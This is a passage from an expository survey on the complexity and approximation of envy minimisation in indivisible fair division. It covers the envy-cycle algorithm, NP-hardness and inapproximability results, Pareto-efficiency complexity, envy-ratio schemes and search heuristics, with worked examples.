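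Suppose Dana values a lamp at 2, a desk at 5 and a chair at 4, and Eli values them at 6, 3 and 4. If the lamp goes to Dana first, Eli envies her. Nobody envies Eli, so he gets the desk. Now Dana prefers the desk to her lamp and Eli prefers the lamp to his desk, which makes a cycle, so they swap. Neither now envies the other, so the chair can go to either. If Dana gets it, Eli values her bundle at 7 and his own at 6. The final envy is 1, well below the bound of 6.

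The bound holds because each step preserves it. Before a good arrives, nobody envies the agent who is about to receive it. The good adds at most $\alpha$ to the value others place on her bundle, so nobody ends up envying her by more than $\alpha$. Swaps also preserve the bound, since the bundles stay intact and everyone who changes bundles gets a better one. The same reasoning shows that removing the most recently added good from any bundle would end all envy towards it. This property is now called EF1, and Goldberg and colleagues trace the idea to this attempt to bound envy.

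The running time is $O(mn^3)$, meaning at most some constant times $mn^3$ steps. Finding a cycle and carrying out the swap takes about $n^2$ steps. Every swap removes at least one arrow, because outsiders' arrows follow the bundles to their new owners, while each agent in the cycle envies fewer bundles now that she holds one she envied. Each new good adds fewer than $n$ arrows, so there can be at most $mn$ swaps. For 100 agents and 1,000 goods, $mn^3$ is a billion, which takes about a second on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

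Swaps also reduce total envy. Outsiders feel exactly as much envy as before, and everyone in the cycle compares the same set of bundles with a better one of her own. An allocation with minimum total envy therefore never contains a cycle. If the procedure also clears any cycles left after the last good, at most one agent in each pair envies the other, which gives

$$e_{\text{total}}(A) \le \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\alpha.$$

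This bound is much weaker than the one on maximum envy, but it has to grow roughly with the square of $n$. If 100 people want 50 identical laptops, each worth $\alpha$ to everyone, total envy is lowest when 50 people get one laptop each. The other 50 each envy all 50 recipients, so total envy is $2{,}500\alpha$. The bound is $4{,}950\alpha$.

Even so, the result may not have the minimum envy. Suppose two people both value five goods at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Because their valuations are identical, envy cycles never arise, and each good goes to whoever has less so far. If the goods are allocated in the order given, one person gets 4, 6 and 8, worth 18, and the other gets 5 and 7, worth 12, which leaves an envy of 6. Allocating them from most to least valuable gives shares of 17 and 13, and an envy of 4. The minimum is zero, because one person could get 7 and 8 and the other 4, 5 and 6, with both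 shares worth 15.

### Too many bundles to ask about

With general valuations, an algorithm may not even be able to collect the information it needs. Lipton and colleagues assume that the algorithm learns the valuations by asking how much a given person values a given bundle. They prove that any deterministic algorithm that always finds the minimum must, in the worst case, ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of goods.

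Their construction has two people and an even number of goods, $m = 2k$. Both people value a bundle of fewer than $k$ goods at 0 and a bundle of more than $k$ goods at 1. When the goods are split into two halves of $k$ goods, each person values one half at 1 and the other at 0, and the choice of half is independent for each split. Four goods have three such splits, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible valuations. For 20 goods there are 92,378 splits and $2^{92{,}378}$ possible valuations.

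If both people have the same valuation, any allocation gives one of them a bundle that both value at 1 and the other a bundle that both value at 0, so the minimum envy is 1. If their valuations differ on even one split, that split can give each person the half that only she values, so the minimum envy is 0.

An algorithm that makes fewer than 92,378 queries about 20 goods can't always find an allocation with minimum envy. Every answer is 0 or 1, so there are fewer possible series of answers than valuations, and some two different valuations, $u$ and $v$, must lead to the same queries and answers. The algorithm therefore returns the same allocation whether the first person has $u$ and the second has $v$, or the other way round. Each case has an envy-free allocation, but no allocation is envy-free in both. The queries and answers are also the same when both people have $u$, and then no envy-free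 allocation exists, so deciding whether one exists also takes at least 92,378 queries. For 40 goods the bound is about 69 billion.

This hardness result concerns the number of questions an algorithm must ask, not its computing steps, so unlike most hardness results in this field it would hold even if P equalled NP. The envy-cycle algorithm needs only a modest number of questions because it aims to bound the maximum envy by $\alpha$ rather than minimise it. For these valuations that bound is trivial, since a single good can raise a bundle's value from 0 to 1, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 1, and no allocation has a maximum envy above 1.

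People may also answer dishonestly. Lipton and colleagues show that any procedure that always finds the minimum sometimes rewards lying, even when valuations are additive and each person's values must sum to 1, which stops people from gaining by inflating all their values. In their example, two people share two large goods, $a$ and $b$, and 100 eggs. The first person values $a$ at 0.45 and $b$ at 0.35, the second values them the other way round, and both value each egg at 0.002. In every envy-free allocation, each person gets her favourite large good and at least 25 eggs. Suppose the procedure would give them 50 eggs each. If the first person claims to value $a$ at 0.398 and $b$ at 0.402, every allocation that is envy-free under the reported values gives her $a$ and at least 51 eggs. Whatever number of eggs the procedure would give each person, at least one of them can gain by a similar lie.

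### Splitting a list of numbers

When valuations are additive, $m$ questions per person are enough to learn them completely. Lipton and colleagues show that finding the minimum envy is still NP-hard, even for two people with the same additive valuation.

When two people agree on what everything is worth, only the one with the less valuable bundle can feel envy, and the amount is the difference in value:

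$$e_{\max}(A) = e_{\text{total}}(A) = |v(A_1) - v(A_2)|.$$

An envy-free allocation therefore splits the goods into two bundles of equal value. Deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums is the Partition problem, which is NP-complete. The reduction from Partition creates one good for each number, and both people value the good at that number. The list has an equal split exactly when the goods have a complete envy-free allocation.

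Goods worth 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have an equal split, as we saw, so their minimum envy is 0. Goods worth 3, 5, 6 and 7 total 21, which is odd, so they have no equal split. The best allocation puts 3 and 7 against 5 and 6, which is 10 against 11, so the minimum is 1. An odd total quickly proves that some envy is unavoidable, but often there is no quick proof. Goods worth 4, 5, 6 and 9 total 24, but no set of them adds up to 12. The minimum is 2, with 4 and 9 against 5 and 6. We can check this by trying all eight splits, but 100 goods have about $6 \times 10^{29}$ splits, which is too many to try.

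Partition is one of the easier NP-complete problems, because it is hard only when the numbers have many digits. For 100 goods worth at most 1,000 each, a computer can go through them one by one and keep a list of every total that some set of them reaches. The list never has more than about 100,000 entries, so this pseudopolynomial method finishes quickly.

Small values no longer make the problem easy when there are many people. Bredereck and colleagues prove that the existence question is strongly NP-hard for identical additive valuations, meaning it stays NP-hard even if no value exceeds some fixed power of the size of the instance. Their proof also covers partial allocations that assign at least one good. They start from the problem of dividing $3q$ numbers into $q$ triples that each sum to $b$. Each number $x$ becomes a good worth $x + b$, and they add $2q+1$ special goods worth $4b$ each.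 All the goods are to be divided among $3q+1$ people with the same valuation.

To avoid envy, everybody's bundle must have the same value, so if anyone gets something, everyone must. There are only $3q$ ordinary goods for $3q+1$ people, so somebody has to hold a special good, and everyone's bundle must be worth at least $4b$. The goods are worth exactly $4b$ per person in total, so nothing can be left over. Each of the $2q+1$ special goods goes to a different person, and the other $q$ people must reach exactly $4b$ with three ordinary goods each, which is possible only if the numbers form the required triples.

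### Why no approximation factor is possible

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has any approximation factor for maximum envy, even one that grows with the number of goods, and even for two people with the same additive valuation. An algorithm with such a factor would have to find an envy-free allocation whenever one exists. If both people valued five goods at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, for example, it would have to find an equal split. One could therefore solve Partition by running the algorithm on the list of numbers and checking whether the two shares are equal.

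The argument uses only one property of maximum envy, discernibility, which means that it is zero exactly when an allocation is envy-free. Total envy, the other six measures in the table of eight and Chaudhuri's measure also have this property. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor for minimising any of them.

Measures without the property can be easy to minimise. With additive valuations, the signed sum is lowest when every good goes to the person who values it most, and finding that allocation takes one pass through the list of goods. Feldman and Kirman's cut-off at zero makes the sum hard to minimise. A measure that counts only the part of each envy above $\alpha$ is also easy to minimise, because the envy-cycle algorithm always brings it to zero.

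Allowing a fixed margin of error instead of a factor does not help either. If an algorithm always came within 1,000 of the minimum, we could multiply every value by 1,001, so that every possible amount of envy is a multiple of 1,001. When the minimum is zero, the algorithm must return an allocation with envy of at most 1,000, which can only be zero. This argument does not rule out a guarantee like $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ grows with the values.

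Lipton and colleagues also tried adding 1 to maximum envy, so that the quantity to minimise is never below 1. The envy-cycle algorithm then has an approximation factor of $1 + \alpha$, since its result is at most $1 + \alpha$ and the minimum is at least 1. This guarantee is poor when values are large, but they found that little improvement is possible because, for any constant $c$, no polynomial-time algorithm has an approximation factor of $2^{m^c}$ unless P = NP.

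A scaling argument like the one above shows why. Take a list of $m$ numbers and multiply them all by $M = 2^{m^c}$. If the list has an equal split, the minimum envy is still 0, and adding 1 makes it 1. If it has no equal split, the minimum envy is at least $M$, and adding 1 makes it at least $M+1$. An algorithm with factor $M$ would therefore return at most $M$ when an equal split exists and at least $M+1$ when none does, so its answer would reveal which case holds. $M$ is enormous, but it has only about $m^c$ binary digits, so the input stays reasonably short.

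Adding 1 was unlikely to help much, since the amount it represents depends on the unit, changing from a dollar to a cent if someone converts the values from dollars to cents.

The difficulty remains even when the minimum is never zero. Multiplying a list of whole numbers with an even total by $M$ and adding one more good worth 1 makes the total value odd, so two people with this valuation never have an envy-free allocation. If the original list has an equal split, whoever gets the extra good is ahead by 1, and the minimum envy is 1. Otherwise, any two parts of the original list differ by at least 2, and the minimum envy is at least $2M - 1$. With $M = 1{,}000$, the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 gives a minimum of 1, and the list 4, 5, 6, 9 gives a minimum of 1,999. An algorithm that came within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum could tell the two lists apart. Lipton and colleagues concluded that the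 ratio between the values of two bundles is a better objective than the difference, and they obtained good approximations for it in some cases.

### Is minimising harder than deciding existence?

For additive valuations, the existence question and the threshold question are both NP-complete. Both are in NP, and the reduction from Partition shows that the existence question is NP-hard. The threshold question is therefore NP-hard too, since the existence question is its special case $k = 0$. Each question reduces to the other in polynomial time, so neither is harder in this sense. These results hold for total envy, maximum envy and every discernible measure computable in polynomial time.

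Finding the minimum takes only a moderate number of threshold questions, by the same halving method that worked for Ann and Ben. Suppose that all values are whole numbers. The bundles that agent $i$ might envy do not overlap, so her envies add up to at most what she thinks all the goods are worth. The total envy of any allocation is therefore between 0 and

$$V = \sum_i v_i(\text{all goods}).$$

The method therefore needs about $\log_2 V$ questions to an oracle for NP. With 100 agents, 1,000 goods and values of up to a million, $V$ is at most $10^{11}$, so 37 questions are enough. Recovering an allocation one good at a time takes at most 99 more questions per good, or 99,000 in total. An oracle that answers only existence questions would also be enough, because the existence question is NP-complete, so one can translate every threshold question into an existence question about a different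 set of agents and goods.

So a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists would give one for finding the minimum envy, and the reverse is obvious. However, knowing whether an envy-free allocation exists may reveal little about the minimum in the same instance. In the instances with an extra good worth 1, the total is always odd, so no envy-free allocation exists, but finding the minimum is still NP-hard. Existence is also easy to decide, and envy hard to minimise, under the more natural restriction that everybody receives exactly one house.

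The two tasks also differ in what proves an answer correct. An envy-free allocation proves that the minimum envy is zero, but an allocation with some envy does not prove that no other allocation has less. A better allocation would disprove a claim of optimality, so deciding whether a given allocation is optimal is in coNP.

Confirming that an allocation has minimum envy is coNP-complete, even for two people with the same additive valuation. For example, doubling the numbers in the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 gives goods worth 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, to which we add goods worth 29, 60 and 89. If one person gets the goods worth 89 and 29, for a total of 118, and the other gets the rest, for a total of 120, the envy is 2. The only way to do better is to give one person the good worth 89 and the other the goods worth 29 and 60, which balance exactly, and to split the other five goods equally. The allocation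 is therefore optimal exactly when the original list has no equal split. This list has one, so the allocation is not optimal. The same construction works for any list with an even total $2T$, with extra goods worth $2T-1$, $4T$ and $6T-1$. A fast way to confirm that allocations are optimal would therefore give a fast way to solve Partition.

### Envy-free and Pareto-efficient

All these problems require complete allocations, which can still give goods to people who have no use for them. Pareto efficiency rules this out whenever somebody else would value the goods. But deciding whether an allocation that is both envy-free and Pareto-efficient exists appears to be harder than any of the problems above.

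The extra difficulty comes from checking Pareto-efficiency. Envy-freeness can be confirmed by comparing the bundles, but confirming Pareto-efficiency means ruling out every other allocation that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The full question is whether there is an envy-free allocation that no other allocation improves on in this way. Questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that every $y$ passes some quick test?" make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is on the first level, and its questions have the simpler form "is there an $x$ that passes some quick test?"

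Bouveret and Lang (2005), in *Efficiency and envy-freeness in fair division of indivisible goods*, proved that the question is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, so every problem in $\Sigma_2^p$ reduces to it. Their theorem is about people who find each bundle either satisfactory or not. Each person's preferences are written as a logical formula, such as "$a$, or both $b$ and $c$", which keeps the input short without requiring preferences to be additive. The theorem holds even if adding a good never makes a satisfactory bundle unsatisfactory.

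The journal version, *Efficiency and Envy-freeness in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Bouveret and Lang, 2008), includes an example with three people and three goods. The first person wants $a$, or both $b$ and $c$. The second wants $a$, and the third wants $a$ or $b$. Four allocations are Pareto-efficient (ignoring goods that make no difference), and each satisfies two people and leaves the other envious. Seven allocations are envy-free if goods can remain unallocated, such as the one that gives $b$ to the third person and leaves $a$ and $c$ with nobody. No allocation is both Pareto-efficient and envy-free.

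Their proof includes two people with identical wishes who both need the same good, so at most one can be satisfied. To avoid envy, an allocation has to leave both unsatisfied. It is then Pareto-efficient only if neither could be satisfied without disappointing someone else. The "for every" arises because one has to find a way of satisfying the others that blocks every way of satisfying either of these two.

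This theorem did not settle the additive case, because no additive valuation can express a wish for "$b$ and $c$ together but neither alone". In 2008 Bouveret and Lang knew only that the additive version is NP-hard and in $\Sigma_2^p$, and they conjectured that it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. De Keijzer proved this the same year in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems* (2008), and de Keijzer and co-authors published the proof in *On the complexity of efficiency and envy-freeness in fair division* (2009). They also proved that deciding whether a given allocation is Pareto-efficient is coNP-complete with additive valuations.

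The complexity depends on both the kind of efficiency and how people express their preferences. The table lists the complexity of deciding whether an envy-free allocation with some further property exists. The classes $\Theta_2^p$ and $\Delta_2^p$ consist of the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, using a logarithmic number of queries for $\Theta_2^p$ and a polynomial number for $\Delta_2^p$. Both lie between NP and $\Sigma_2^p$.

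| Property besides envy-freeness | Preferences | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| complete | additive | NP-complete |
| complete | all-or-nothing, two identical agents | NP-complete |
| satisfies as many agents as possible | all-or-nothing | $\Theta_2^p$-complete |
| maximises utilitarian welfare | formulas with numerical weights, two identical agents | $\Delta_2^p$-complete |
| Pareto-efficient | all-or-nothing | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
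| Pareto-efficient | additive | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Pareto-efficient | additive, identical | NP-complete |
| Pareto-efficient | additive, every good worth 0 or 1 | NP-complete |

In 2007, Chevaleyre and colleagues cited the result in the second row as holding even when extra goods never make an agent worse off. But the proof Bouveret and Lang gave in 2008 does not work under that condition, and they left the two-agent case as a conjecture.

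The last two rows are easier because Pareto efficiency is easy to check. If everybody has the same additive valuation, the bundles' values add up to the same total once every valuable good has an owner, so nobody can gain unless someone else loses. If every good is worth 0 or 1 to each person, an allocation is Pareto-efficient when each good that anyone wants goes to somebody who wants it. The question is easier still in a few other cases. For example, Bouveret and Lang show that a matching algorithm can answer it in polynomial time when each person wants any one good from a list, like patients waiting for a compatible kidney. But *Complexity of Efficient and Envy-Free Resource Allocation* finds that having few agents or few different utility values usually does not make the problem much easier.

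Minimising envy over complete allocations may look like another second-level problem, since it also involves finding an allocation that no other allocation beats. The difference is that total envy puts all allocations on a single scale. A binary search finds the lowest point on the scale, and after that one only has to compare an allocation's total envy with this number. Pareto efficiency compares allocations person by person, so there is no single number to search for. With additive valuations, the threshold question is therefore easier than the question of an envy-free and Pareto-efficient allocation, unless NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ turn out to be the same class. (If P = NP, all of these problems have polynomial-time algorithms.)

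Minimising envy is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the allocation has to be Pareto-efficient instead of complete. Deciding whether some Pareto-efficient allocation has a total envy of at most $k$ is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard for additive valuations, because the case $k = 0$ is the problem that de Keijzer and co-authors classified. It is also in $\Sigma_2^p$, because one can guess an allocation, add up its envy and ask an NP oracle whether another allocation Pareto-dominates it.

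These classifications describe the worst case, and typical instances may be much easier. Conati, Niskanen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations under Dichotomous Preferences using SAT*, built algorithms for all-or-nothing preferences around a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. A single run of the solver can decide whether a complete envy-free allocation exists. For Pareto efficiency, their method finds an envy-free allocation, searches for another that improves on it, and uses any improvement to narrow the next search. They extended this method to look for the Pareto-efficient allocation with the least envy when none is envy-free. The problem remains $\Sigma_2^p$-complete even if each person's formula lists at most four acceptable combinations of up to three goods and each good matters to at most three people. In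 their experiments, however, the approach found envy-free, Pareto-efficient allocations for up to hundreds of agents.

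## Envy objectives that can be approximated, 2004 to 2026

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an approximation factor for total envy or maximum envy, because the minimum may be zero. The underlying problem is that envy is a difference between two values, and small errors in the values can change that difference greatly. If Ann values her own bundle at 1,000 and Ben's at 1,001, a 0.1% error in either value can double her envy or remove it.

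An objective can be approximated when small errors in the values cause only small relative errors in the objective. An algorithm can then round the values, solve the simpler problem, and still come close to the minimum. Objectives based on ratios of values have this property, and so does envy added up over time in some cases.

### The envy-ratio

Lipton and colleagues proposed minimising the largest factor by which anybody prefers another person's bundle to her own:

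$$\text{ratio}(A) = \max_{i,j}\; \max\left\{1,\; \frac{v_i(A_j)}{v_i(A_i)}\right\}$$

Someone who values her own bundle at 8 and her neighbour's at 10 has an envy-ratio of 1.25, whatever units she uses. An error of 1% in each value changes the ratio by at most about 2%. The lowest possible ratio is 1, which occurs when nobody envies anybody.

The envy-ratio can have an approximation factor because it starts from 1. Chaudhuri's measure from 1986 uses the same ratios but subtracts 1 from each, so its minimum can be zero and no approximation factor is possible. With a factor of 1.1 for the envy-ratio, an algorithm may return an allocation in which somebody values another bundle at 1.1 times her own, even if an envy-free allocation exists. Deciding whether the minimum is exactly 1 is still NP-complete, since it means deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists.

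The ratio, like Chaudhuri's measure, is useless when there are fewer goods than people and everyone wants every good, because every complete allocation then has an infinite ratio.

### Goods as jobs

If everybody has the same additive valuation, the envy-ratio is the value of the best bundle divided by the value of the worst. Lipton and colleagues point out that minimising it is then a scheduling problem, in which people correspond to identical machines, goods to jobs, and the value of a good to the time a job takes. The aim is to minimise the ratio of the latest machine finishing time to the earliest.

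Graham's greedy algorithm, from the 1960s, sorts the goods from most to least valuable and gives each one to whoever has the least total value so far. Coffman and Langston proved in 1984 that the algorithm keeps this ratio within 1.4 times the smallest possible.

An example with two people and goods worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 shows that the greedy algorithm's approximation factor can't be lower than 1.4. The algorithm gives each person a 3 and then a 2, for a total of 5 each. The last good brings one of them to 7, so the ratio is 7/5, or 1.4. The best allocation gives one person both 3s and the other all three 2s, so each has 6 and the ratio is 1. If envy is measured as a difference instead, the greedy algorithm's envy is 2 and the minimum is 0, so the algorithm has no finite approximation factor.

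Lipton and colleagues improved on 1.4 with a PTAS. Let $L$ be the total value of the goods divided by the number of people. A good worth at least $L$ can go to somebody who gets nothing else, without making the ratio worse. If all the goods are worth less than $L$, some optimal allocation gives everyone a bundle worth between $L/2$ and $2L$. For this case the scheme has four steps:

1. Choose a precision $\lambda$, and round every good worth more than $L/\lambda$ up to a multiple of $L/\lambda^2$.
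2. Pool the smaller goods and replace them with equal pieces worth $L/\lambda$ each. The goods now have only a limited number of different values, which does not depend on how many goods or people there are. The same is true of the kinds of bundle worth between $L/2$ and $2L$.
3. For every pair of limits $u_1$ and $u_2$, check whether everybody can get a bundle worth at least $u_1$ and at most $u_2$. The unknowns are how many people get each kind of bundle, and an algorithm by Lenstra solves such problems in polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed.
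4. Take the pair with the smallest ratio $u_2/u_1$ and convert the solution back into an allocation of the original goods.

A precision of $\lambda = 56/\varepsilon$ is enough to get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For an error of 10%, this means $\lambda = 560$, which allows over 300,000 different values and an enormous number of kinds of bundle. The scheme is therefore mainly of theoretical interest. If the number of people is fixed, there is also a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS).

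These schemes are consistent with the hardness of splitting a list of numbers equally. Multiplying the lists 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 4, 5, 6, 9 by 1,000 and adding a good worth 1 gave instances with minimum envies of 1 and 1,999. Their minimum envy-ratios are about 1.00007 and 1.18, so an algorithm with a factor of 1.2 might not distinguish them, but a factor of 1.1 would be enough. But when the numbers have many digits, the ratios for lists that can and cannot be split equally can be so close that distinguishing them requires an extremely small $\varepsilon$, and the running time becomes exponential in the number of digits.

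### When people disagree about values

Lipton and colleagues left open how well an algorithm could do when agents' valuations differ. Nguyen and Rothe (2013), in *Envy-Ratio and Average-Nash Social Welfare Optimization in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation factor below 3/2 unless P = NP. This holds even if every good is worth 0, 1 or 3 to each agent.

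The proof uses Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether triples can be chosen from a list so that every element is in exactly one chosen triple. A small example shows how such a problem can produce a gap of 3/2. Three agents share six goods, numbered 1 to 6, and a prize. Each agent values the prize at 3, the goods in her own triple at 1 each, and the other goods at 0. If the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the agents with the first and last triples can receive all the goods in them, and the other agent can receive the prize. Each agent then values her bundle at 3 and envies nobody, so the ratio is 1.

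If {4, 5, 6} becomes {2, 5, 6}, any two of the triples overlap, so two agents can't both have complete triples. At least one agent without the prize has a bundle worth at most 2 to her, and she values the prize at 3. The ratio is therefore at least 3/2 in every allocation. With more agents and prizes, the same construction works for any list of triples, so an algorithm with a factor below 3/2 would solve Exact Cover by 3-Sets.

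Goldberg and colleagues cite a longer article, Nguyen and Rothe (2014), *Minimizing envy and maximizing average Nash social welfare*, for the related result that minimising the envy-ratio is APX-hard. Unless P = NP, the problem therefore has no PTAS, and the scheme for identical valuations can't extend to the general case.

The difficulty comes from having many agents. For any fixed number of agents, Nguyen and Rothe have an FPTAS based on dynamic programming, even when valuations differ. A method of this kind adds the goods one at a time and records, for each partial allocation, how much every agent values every bundle. If two partial allocations have nearly the same record, adding the remaining goods in the same way gives nearly the same results, so the method needs to keep only one of them. For $n$ agents the record has $n^2$ numbers, which is 4 for two agents but 100 for ten, so the method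 soon becomes impractical as $n$ grows.

They also found that the problem is easy for any number of agents when there are exactly as many goods as agents. If everyone values every good, an agent with nothing would have an infinite ratio, so each agent must get exactly one good. Because every good has an owner, each agent compares her own good with her favourite among all the goods. Her ratio therefore depends only on which good she gets, and matching algorithms can find the best assignment in polynomial time.

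Agents may have reason to lie about their values, as they do when the aim is to minimise maximum envy. Nguyen and Rothe show that no truthful procedure, one in which no agent can gain by lying, has an approximation factor below 2 for the envy-ratio, even with unlimited computing time.

Ratios also fit into the three-level scheme that Chevaleyre and colleagues built from differences. Let $r_i$ be the largest of agent $i$'s ratios, or 1 if she envies nobody. One can then combine these numbers in several ways:

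$$\max_i r_i, \qquad \sum_i r_i, \qquad \prod_i r_i$$

According to Netzer, Meisels and Zivan (2015), in *Distributed envy minimization for resource allocation*, Nguyen and Rothe showed that the maximum and the product both have an FPTAS for a fixed number of agents. This is because rounding that changes each ratio by at most 1% changes the maximum by at most 1% and the product for three agents by at most about 3%. The sum would also change by at most 1%.

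The choice between minimising the maximum, the sum or the product of the agents' envy ratios affects how an allocation distributes envy. Suppose the ratios are 2, 2 and 1 in one allocation and 3, 1 and 1 in another. The first has the lower maximum, the sums are equal, and the second has the lower product, 3 rather than 4. Minimising the product therefore tends to concentrate envy on one agent, unlike maximising the product of people's utilities, which economists often recommend because it spreads utility evenly.

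### Searching for the minimum directly

Measuring envy as a ratio makes approximation possible, but someone who cares about differences in value still has to minimise the differences. Netzer and colleagues do this with search algorithms that have no polynomial-time guarantee. Their examples include nurses dividing shifts, where letting nurses pay one another to swap may be unacceptable.

They minimise either maximum envy or the sum of the agents' worst envies. In one of their examples, agent 1 values good $r_1$ at 3, agent 2 values $r_1$ at 3 and $r_2$ at 6, and agent 3 values $r_2$ at 4. Giving each good to someone who wants it leaves four allocations:

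| $r_1$ goes to | $r_2$ goes to | Agent 1's worst envy | Agent 2's worst envy | Agent 3's worst envy | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| agent 1 | agent 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| agent 2 | agent 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| agent 2 | agent 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The sum is lowest in the top row and the maximum is lowest in the bottom row.

Their exact method is a branch-and-bound search that stores the best complete allocation found so far and discards any partial allocation that can't beat it. The agents take turns in a fixed order to claim goods, and message one another their envy. Once an agent has finished claiming goods, her envy can't fall as others receive more, so the envy at any stage is a lower bound on the final envy.

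Two refinements make the bound stronger. Once an agent has had her turn, the remaining goods will all go to others, so the bound can already include her envy of whoever gets the best one. If an agent who has not had her turn would be envious even after getting everything left, that envy is unavoidable, so the bound can include it too.

In the example, the search finds the top row first, with a sum of 4. If agent 2 turns down $r_2$ instead, $r_2$ has to go to agent 3, and agent 2's envy will be 6. That is already more than 4, so the search can drop this option without asking agent 3. If agent 1 gives up $r_1$, her own envy is 3, and the two ways to continue have sums of 7 and 6, so the minimum is 4.

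Netzer and colleagues tested the exact search on random problems with 15 goods, where each agent wanted 5 to 7 goods and valued each of them from 1 to 100. When each agent wanted 5 goods, the lowest possible maximum envy averaged 0 for seven agents, 6 for ten and 26 for fourteen. In similar tests with 20 goods, the envy-cycle algorithm produced allocations with a maximum envy close to the highest value of any good. The algorithm's guarantee is therefore fairly close to its usual results, but the true minimum is often much lower.

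For larger problems they use local search, which starts with an allocation and keeps making small improvements. Moving one good at a time often gets stuck. For example, if two agents each hold one good and prefer the other's, moving either good leaves someone with nothing, although swapping them would benefit both. The method therefore alternates between moving single goods and passing whole bundles along a chain of agents. Each agent except the last envies the next agent and takes her bundle, and the last agent takes the first agent's bundle. The last agent may lose, as long as the others gain more in total. Envy cycles are the special case in which everyone gains.

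In tests with 150 goods and 50 to 150 agents, the combined method reached sums as low as a fifth of those reached by single moves alone. In a typical run with 150 agents, single moves reduced the sum from about 20,000 to 5,000, and passing bundles along chains then reduced it to about 1,000. A version for maximum envy produced less than half the envy of the envy-cycle algorithm for mid-range numbers of agents. These searches are not guaranteed to get close to the minimum, since they can stop at an allocation that is far from it but that no small change improves.

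A third method looks for low envy among Pareto-optimal allocations. It first treats the goods as divisible and gives every agent the same budget. At market-clearing prices, the resulting allocation is envy-free and Pareto-optimal, but it may split some goods between agents. The method then gives each split good entirely to one of the agents who held part of it. The allocation remains Pareto-optimal because any exchange that improved on it would, in smaller quantities, also have improved on the divisible allocation.

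This avoids the very hard problem of finding the Pareto-optimal allocation with the least envy, but again gives no tight guarantee about the envy. In experiments with 150 goods, the maximum envy was consistently below the bound for the envy-cycle algorithm. With 80 to 140 agents, local search produced allocations with less envy but did not ensure Pareto optimality.

### Sharing out the envy

Adding up the agents' worst envies can put most of the burden on one person, while minimising the largest pays no attention to anyone else. Shams, Beynier and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing and balancing envy among agents using Ordered Weighted Average*, consider everything in between. They sort the agents' worst envies from largest to smallest, $e_1^{\downarrow} \ge e_2^{\downarrow} \ge \dots \ge e_n^{\downarrow}$, and minimise

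$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k\, e_k^{\downarrow}, \qquad \alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_n \ge 0.$$

People are ranked by envy and weights are assigned by rank, with the largest going to the most envious person. Weights of 1, 0, …, 0 give the maximum envy, and equal weights give the sum of everyone's envy.

In one of their examples, the three agents' worst envies are 0, 3 and 2 in one allocation and 4, 0 and 1 in another, so both total 5. Weighting the envies by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, from largest to smallest, gives scores of 2 and 2.25. The lower score favours the first allocation, where the envy is spread more evenly.

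Sorting is awkward for optimisation software, because the order of the agents depends on the allocation one is looking for. Shams and colleagues avoid it with a standard trick. The sum of the $k$ largest envies is the smallest possible value of

$$k r + \sum_i \max\{0,\, e_i - r\}$$

over all numbers $r$. For envies of 3, 2 and 0 and $k = 2$, the best choice is $r = 2$, which gives $4 + 1 = 5$. A weighted average with non-increasing weights is a combination of such sums, so the whole problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a format that standard software can solve.

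They tried this on 3,535 instances from Spliddit, a website that people used to divide real goods. The software solved every instance exactly within the limit of one minute each. An envy-free allocation existed in 65.4% of the instances, and minimising envy finds one whenever it exists. Maximising the product of the agents' utilities, a popular alternative, gave an envy-free allocation in only 57.2%. However, it always gives a Pareto-optimal allocation, while the envy-minimising allocations were Pareto-optimal in 77% to 79% of instances.

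At least 99.3% of the envy-minimising allocations also satisfied EF1. Shams and colleagues nevertheless prove that EF1 can fail for every choice of non-increasing weights. Their example has four agents and five goods:

| | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ | $g_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

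The best allocation gives $g_1$ to agent 1, the three small goods to agent 2, $g_5$ to agent 4 and nothing to agent 3. (Agents 1 and 2 have the same values, so swapping their bundles gives an equally good allocation.) Agents 2 and 3 each have a worst envy of 14. If agent 3 got one of the small goods, her worst envy would fall by 1, but agent 2's would rise by 2. The allocation violates EF1 because agent 3 still envies agent 2 after any one of the small goods is removed.

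Total envy gives a different result here because it also counts agent 3's envy of agents 1 and 2. That allocation has a total envy of 44. The minimum is 39, reached by giving $g_1$ to agent 3, $g_5$ to agent 4, and splitting the three small goods two and one between agents 1 and 2. This allocation does satisfy EF1.

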